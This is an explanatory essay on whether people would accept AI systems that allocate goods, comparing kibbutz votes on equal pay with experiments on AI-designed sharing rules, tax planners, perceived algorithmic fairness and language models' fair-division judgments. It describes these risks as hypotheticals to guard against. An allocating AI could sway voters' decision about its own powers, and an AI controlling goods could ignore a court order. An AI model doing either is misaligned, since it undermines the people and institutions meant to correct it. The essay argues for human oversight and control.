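Suppose an AI system gives every household an equal share of energy, but makes a bad forecast that leaves many homes cold for a winter. Its operators could correct the fault, compensate people and regain their trust. The kibbutz surveys suggest that support for equal shares might not recover along with that trust. A government would therefore have to ask people separately whether they trusted the system and whether they still thought equal shares were right.

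People might also blame an allocation rule for a failure it did not cause. Many private businesses ran into the same kind of debt in 1985, yet kibbutz members turned against equal pay. This change in attitude lasted longest among those then in their teens and twenties, who would go on voting for half a century. A serious early failure in an AI-run scheme could therefore discredit its allocation rule for decades.

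But kibbutz members lived next to a market economy that offered an obvious alternative. If wages collapsed everywhere, people disappointed with equal shares would have less reason to want market pay and might ask for a different way of sharing. Abramitzky and colleagues also note that crises in market economies tend to increase support for redistribution. People may turn against whichever system they live under when things go wrong. If so, a crisis in a very unequal AI economy could make equal sharing more popular.

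When kibbutz members changed their minds about equal pay, they could act on it, whether they wanted to widen pay gaps or narrow them. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Kibbutzim to narrow salary gaps, help elderly* that delegates from about 100 privatised kibbutzim later voted unanimously to reduce the ratio between the highest and lowest salaries from 4:1 to 3:1. A legal right to vote would not be enough to give people under an AI-run allocation the same power.

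People under AI-run allocation would need to know how the system was treating them. *Loss of democracy in a cooperative kibbutz industry* (2020) describes a kibbutz that never privatised, where the factory did so well that its managers could strengthen their authority without sharing information. Members kept their democratic procedures in name only. An AI system that worked well could weaken oversight in the same way, because satisfied people have little reason to ask for its records. Regularly publishing who received what, in a form that outsiders could check, would make oversight depend less on public discontent.

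Voters would also need something to compare the rule with, as Degania had in its trial year and the example of other kibbutzim. A country could try different rules in different regions, but a single worldwide rule would leave people nothing to compare it with. A trial should have a fixed end date, so that the new rule does not become permanent just because nobody wants to undo it.

The debate would have to be independent of the AI that allocates goods. Kibbutz members argued with their neighbours for two years. If voters instead asked the AI to explain the options, it could influence the decision about its own powers. Separate AI advisers, run by groups with different views, would reduce this risk.

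A 75% threshold for changing a rule protects people who depend on that rule, which is useful if the rule guarantees them a living. It would protect a bad rule equally well, since just over a quarter of voters could keep it in place. One solution could be to let a simple majority suspend a rule but require a larger one to replace it permanently. Another could be to require a large majority to change a minimum income and leave everything above that minimum to ordinary votes.

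Finally, someone would have to be able to carry out the decision. When Degania voted, its own office-holders could change what they paid into members' accounts. In an AI-run allocation, people would need the authority and technical access to change the system's instructions, and another way to distribute goods while it was off. A simple program that paid everyone the same amount might be enough for a few months. Without a backup, voters might keep a rule they disliked because stopping the system would also stop their food and heating.

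## Whether people accept an AI that divides goods

Kibbutz members voted on their sharing rule and enforced it on one another. People living under AI-run allocation might do neither, so they might not accept it. They might accept the share they receive but object to the procedure that produced it. They might also be content with both and still deny that whoever runs the system has the authority to decide. Experiments have tested reactions to shares and procedures, but they provide much less evidence about authority, because participants in a half-hour game don't have to keep living under the system that divides the money.

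### A rule trained to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used AI to design a sharing rule that people would vote for. Groups of four strangers played an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A "referee" then divided the fund. Each group played ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, then voted on which should run a final game.

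The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others:

- Strict equality gives everyone the same share of the fund.
- No redistribution gives each player their own contribution plus 60%.
- Relative contribution pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they put in, so a player who gives 4 coins out of 4 receives twice as much as one who gives 5 out of 10.

Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table includes the coins that the richest player keeps.

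| Rule | Richest player ends with | Each other player ends with | Richest player would end with after contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | 11.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| No redistribution | 13.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Relative contribution | 8.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 |

Strict equality rewards free riding, and contributions fell over the ten rounds under it. Dividing by relative contribution encouraged the poorer players to give more, but the richest player had little reason to contribute.

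To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues recorded how people played and voted, and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to search for a rule that won as many votes as possible from these simulated players. They tested the resulting rule on new groups of people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The resulting rule, which beat every alternative overall, resembled relative contribution but paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins.

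| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | 66% |
| No redistribution | 61% |
| Relative contribution | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own returns | 57% |
| Human referees | 63% |

The lead over relative contribution disappeared when endowments were most unequal. The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

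The rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid mainly the three poorer ones, who formed a majority. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost. High earners in a kibbutz could respond similarly to a rule they disliked, by working less or leaving.

These votes are good evidence that people liked what the AI's rule did, but they don't show that people wanted an AI in charge, because the screens called the referees only "A" and "B". The players were anonymous, so they could not shame free riders as kibbutz members did. This may have made strict equality look weaker than it would be among neighbours.

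Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training a system to win majority votes could harm minorities. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide which policies to adopt.

### Players preferred a simpler rule

The second game was closer to a shared economy. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues gave four players a common pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner handed out units from the pool, and the players decided how many to return. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200. If it ran out, nobody received anything more.

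When the planner gave all players equal shares, the pool usually ran out, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. When it gave players shares in proportion to what they had last returned, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and could never recover.

The researchers then trained an AI planner to maximise the players' total gains. Under its rule, 65% of games lasted, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. The planner typically withheld units from players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

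Koster and colleagues turned the second of these habits into a formula. It divides a fraction *w* of the pool equally and the rest according to past contributions, where

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

and *R* is the number of units in the pool. When the pool holds 150 units, less than 1% of it goes out in equal shares. At 190 the figure is about 32%, and at 198 about 80%. So the formula rewards contributions until the pool is almost full, and only then moves towards equality.

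In a test with 80 groups for each rule, a retrained AI planner produced larger total gains than the formula, but players preferred the formula. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and wanted to play under it again. The formula also produced more equal gains, and the researchers had taken care to explain such simple rules to players, so the experiment cannot separate the appeal of a rule that people understand from the appeal of equality.

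AI could thus help design a sharing rule without running it. A government could publish a formula like this one, and anyone could check their own share. That would be harder if the rule had to account for illness or other individual needs.

Each of these groups had four members and shared a single pool. According to *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), earlier work has not settled whether such planners can sustain cooperation when people share many overlapping local pools. If machines did most of the work, equal shares might also be easier to sustain than they were in the game.

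### Tax rules tested on simulated workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used AI to design taxes for a small simulated economy in which workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. An AI planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and divided the revenue equally among the workers. The workers were also AI programs, and they learned how to earn the most for their effort while the planner learned how to tax them. Some learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax.

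The planner's score was equality multiplied by productivity. The AI's taxes scored about 16% higher than those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For example, a gain of that size would occur if equality rose from 0.50 to 0.60 and productivity fell from 100 to 97, raising the score from 50 to 58.2. The AI's taxes combined a higher top rate with larger subsidies for low earners.

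The 16% advantage did not carry over to an online experiment with paid participants, where the AI's taxes and the Saez formula balanced equality and productivity about equally well. The AI's taxes did better on a measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes. In a later version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) put the advantage at 12% in one simulated world with four workers. Their largest simulation had ten. They warned against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

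More recent simulations use language models to play the taxpayers or set the taxes. In *LLM Economist* (2025), where the simulated workers have personalities such as an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution, the planner achieved about the same welfare as the Saez formula. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model's taxes did better than the formula and best of the four systems tested. Whether AI improves on standard tax theory therefore seems to depend on how the programmers design the simulated economy.

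A simulation can reveal loopholes in a tax before a government tries it on real people, but it can't show whether they would consent to it. Simulated workers can emigrate or fund a campaign against the tax only if the program includes those options. In *LLM Economist*, they can vote to keep or replace the planner. But a language model playing a taxpayer loses nothing under a bad tax, so its vote is at best a forecast of how people would vote. Such forecasts can fail, as in the investment game, where a rule designed for simulated self-interested players worked badly with real people.

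### Human or algorithm

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked people whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to divide their money. Participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. They then chose either the human or the algorithm to redistribute the tokens between themselves and another participant. The human was a stranger with no stake in the result. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people about what would be fair.

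Participants chose the algorithm over the human about 64% of the time. Fear of favouritism does not seem to explain this. In some sessions, the human could see which of two paintings each participant liked, a trivial detail known to make people favour those who share their taste. The preference was almost the same with and without this information. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human.

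After seeing the results, however, participants rated human decisions as slightly fairer, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale after adjusting for what each person received. Ending up with fewer tokens had a larger effect, lowering the fairness rating by 0.9 points, and a decision that fitted no recognised principle of fairness lowered it by 1.4.

The algorithm made more of these inconsistent decisions, 13% compared with 3% for humans, because of how it used the survey. If one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of respondents left the tokens alone and 22% split them. The algorithm chose at random with the same probabilities, and it chose separately for each kind of token. An algorithm that copies public opinion one question at a time can therefore reward a person's talent but ignore the same person's effort, a combination that hardly anyone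 would defend.

The preference for human decisions is also fragile. When Chugunova and Luhan included further sessions in which participants could not choose the decision-maker, the fairness advantage of human decisions fell to about 0.12 points and could have been due to chance.

People who lose out may even judge an AI to be fairer than a human. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments, most of them about imagined decisions at work. In one, 421 American adults read that they and a colleague disagreed over who deserved a bonus and the credit for a project. Either a personnel manager or an AI system decided. Losing the bonus lowered the manager's fairness rating by 2.35 points on a seven-point scale, and the AI's by only 1.51. Those who lost rated the AI about half a point fairer than the manager, while those who won saw no clear difference.

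The two studies may not conflict. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, participants were more satisfied with human decisions mainly when they had not lost tokens. Those who had lost tokens were no more satisfied with human decisions than with the program's, although this pattern was only weakly significant. Losers may suspect that a person dislikes them, but they have less reason to suspect that of a program. Choi and Chao found that people saw AI as unemotional and therefore fairer. AI's perceived advantage shrank when the researchers reminded people that it can be biased too.

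Wider reviews are just as mixed. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) cites a survey in which 54% of respondents expected AI to make the fairer decision and 33% expected a human to. It also cites research in which people thought humans were fairer at tasks that seemed to need intuition. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred algorithms in a range of situations, mainly for their cost, speed and accuracy. AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes a study by Schaap and colleagues, which found that acceptance depended on the benefits and on how much control people kept, not on whether a human or a machine decided.

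### How language models divide goods

A language model could divide goods without anyone giving it a formula, so it would matter which idea of fairness its answers followed. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which two people share three goods that cannot be split. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. The divider may leave a good unassigned.

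| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third good | First good | 35 and 35 | Equal value, but the first person would rather swap |
| First good | Second good | 45 and 40 | Nobody wants to swap |
| First good | Second and third goods | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person gets as much as possible |
| First and third goods | Second good | 80 and 40 | The highest total value |

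Hosseini and Khanna gave ten problems of this kind to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their answers with people's answers from an earlier study. People often chose the division that left the smallest gap in value. The models rarely chose that division unless it also left nobody wanting to swap.

The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers posed the question. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only had to pick the fairest option from a list, they consistently favoured equal divisions. They may therefore have struggled to work out an equal division even though they could recognise one. When the instructions did not mention fairness, the models chose the highest total value, so whoever writes the instructions could change people's shares without announcing a new rule.

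These four models are now old, but newer ones do not necessarily match people better. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same questions, in the same order, as 150 people, asking them to judge shares as recipients. In a typical question, the model is one of four pirates dividing treasure worth $236 to it. It receives items worth $73, more than a quarter of the total, and has to say whether that is acceptable.

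The models' answers matched people's 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, scored 61%, lower than a much smaller model. No model could have scored 100%, because people also disagreed with one another. But the models systematically set a stricter standard for a fair share than people did, and they almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off, which some people did. Training two of the models on the human answers mostly taught them to repeat the most common answer.

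An AI that bargained for a household could therefore reject a share that the household would have accepted, or refuse to give something up for a neighbour. Han and colleagues did not test ideas of fairness based on need or merit, so we can infer little from their results about how models would apply the kibbutz formula of "to each according to his needs".

Agreeing with most people is also a doubtful goal for a system that divides goods. Majorities can be unfair, and kibbutz members changed their minds about equality after living with it. A model trained on their views from 1980 would have poorly predicted what they wanted in 2005.

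### A machine compared with a committee of neighbours

When a kibbutz committee refused a member's request, the member could suspect favouritism, but an AI system has no relatives or personal grudges. Choi and Chao's results suggest that this would help most with refusals, the decisions that cause the most resentment.

Chugunova and Luhan's results seem to count against this argument, because people were no keener on the algorithm when the human decision-maker might be biased. But favouritism based on a shared taste in paintings is very mild. A kibbutz member whose request went to a committee that included an old enemy would have had more to fear. No experiment in this group tested a human decision-maker whom the participants knew.

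On the other hand, people could influence a committee. They could argue with its members, complain about them at dinner or elect others. Complaints cannot shame an AI system, and people can vote it out only if they control those who run it. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites Lee and Baykal's finding that people judged divisions of rent, tasks and goods fairer when they reached them by discussion than when an algorithm calculated them. The 2021 review reports that people saw algorithms as fairer when given some control over the outcome. Human oversight also made algorithms seem fairer, though in one study people still rated purely human decisions higher.

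Chugunova and Luhan found that participants who could choose between a human and an algorithm as the decision-maker rated the decisions no higher than participants who had no choice did. But the choice concerned one small payment from a decision-maker they knew almost nothing about. Kibbutz members chose rules that would govern their income for years, and they could return to the general meeting if the rules worked badly.

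Outside the laboratory, people have protested against algorithms that affected their livelihoods. Choi and Chao mention warehouse workers who demonstrated in 2022 against work targets set by algorithms, and drivers who sued transport companies because they believed algorithms had dismissed them unfairly.

In 2016 Arkansas began to use an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Now they filled in a questionnaire, and the algorithm placed each person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Many people lost care they relied on, and the nurses could neither explain the cuts nor reverse them. Legal-aid lawyers sued, and the case exposed errors in how the software handled conditions such as cerebral palsy. In 2018 a judge stopped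 the state from using the system because officials had not given the public proper notice.

The people affected objected to the outcome because they needed the care, and to the procedure because nobody could tell them how it worked. The court decided that officials lacked the authority to impose the new rule because they had not followed the required steps. Even an accurate algorithm would not have changed that. The challenge succeeded because a state agency was responsible for the algorithm and had to obey the court. If an AI system controlled the goods and could ignore the court's order, winning the case would not change how the goods were allocated.

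The Arkansas system was not a modern AI model, and a better system might have explained its decisions and made fewer mistakes. But better explanations would not always protect people. In Choi and Chao's experiments, participants who thought the AI was fairer were also more willing to accept a decision against them, and so less likely to challenge it if it was wrong. An AI-run allocation could therefore treat people badly and still receive few complaints, especially if they believed that a machine could not be biased.
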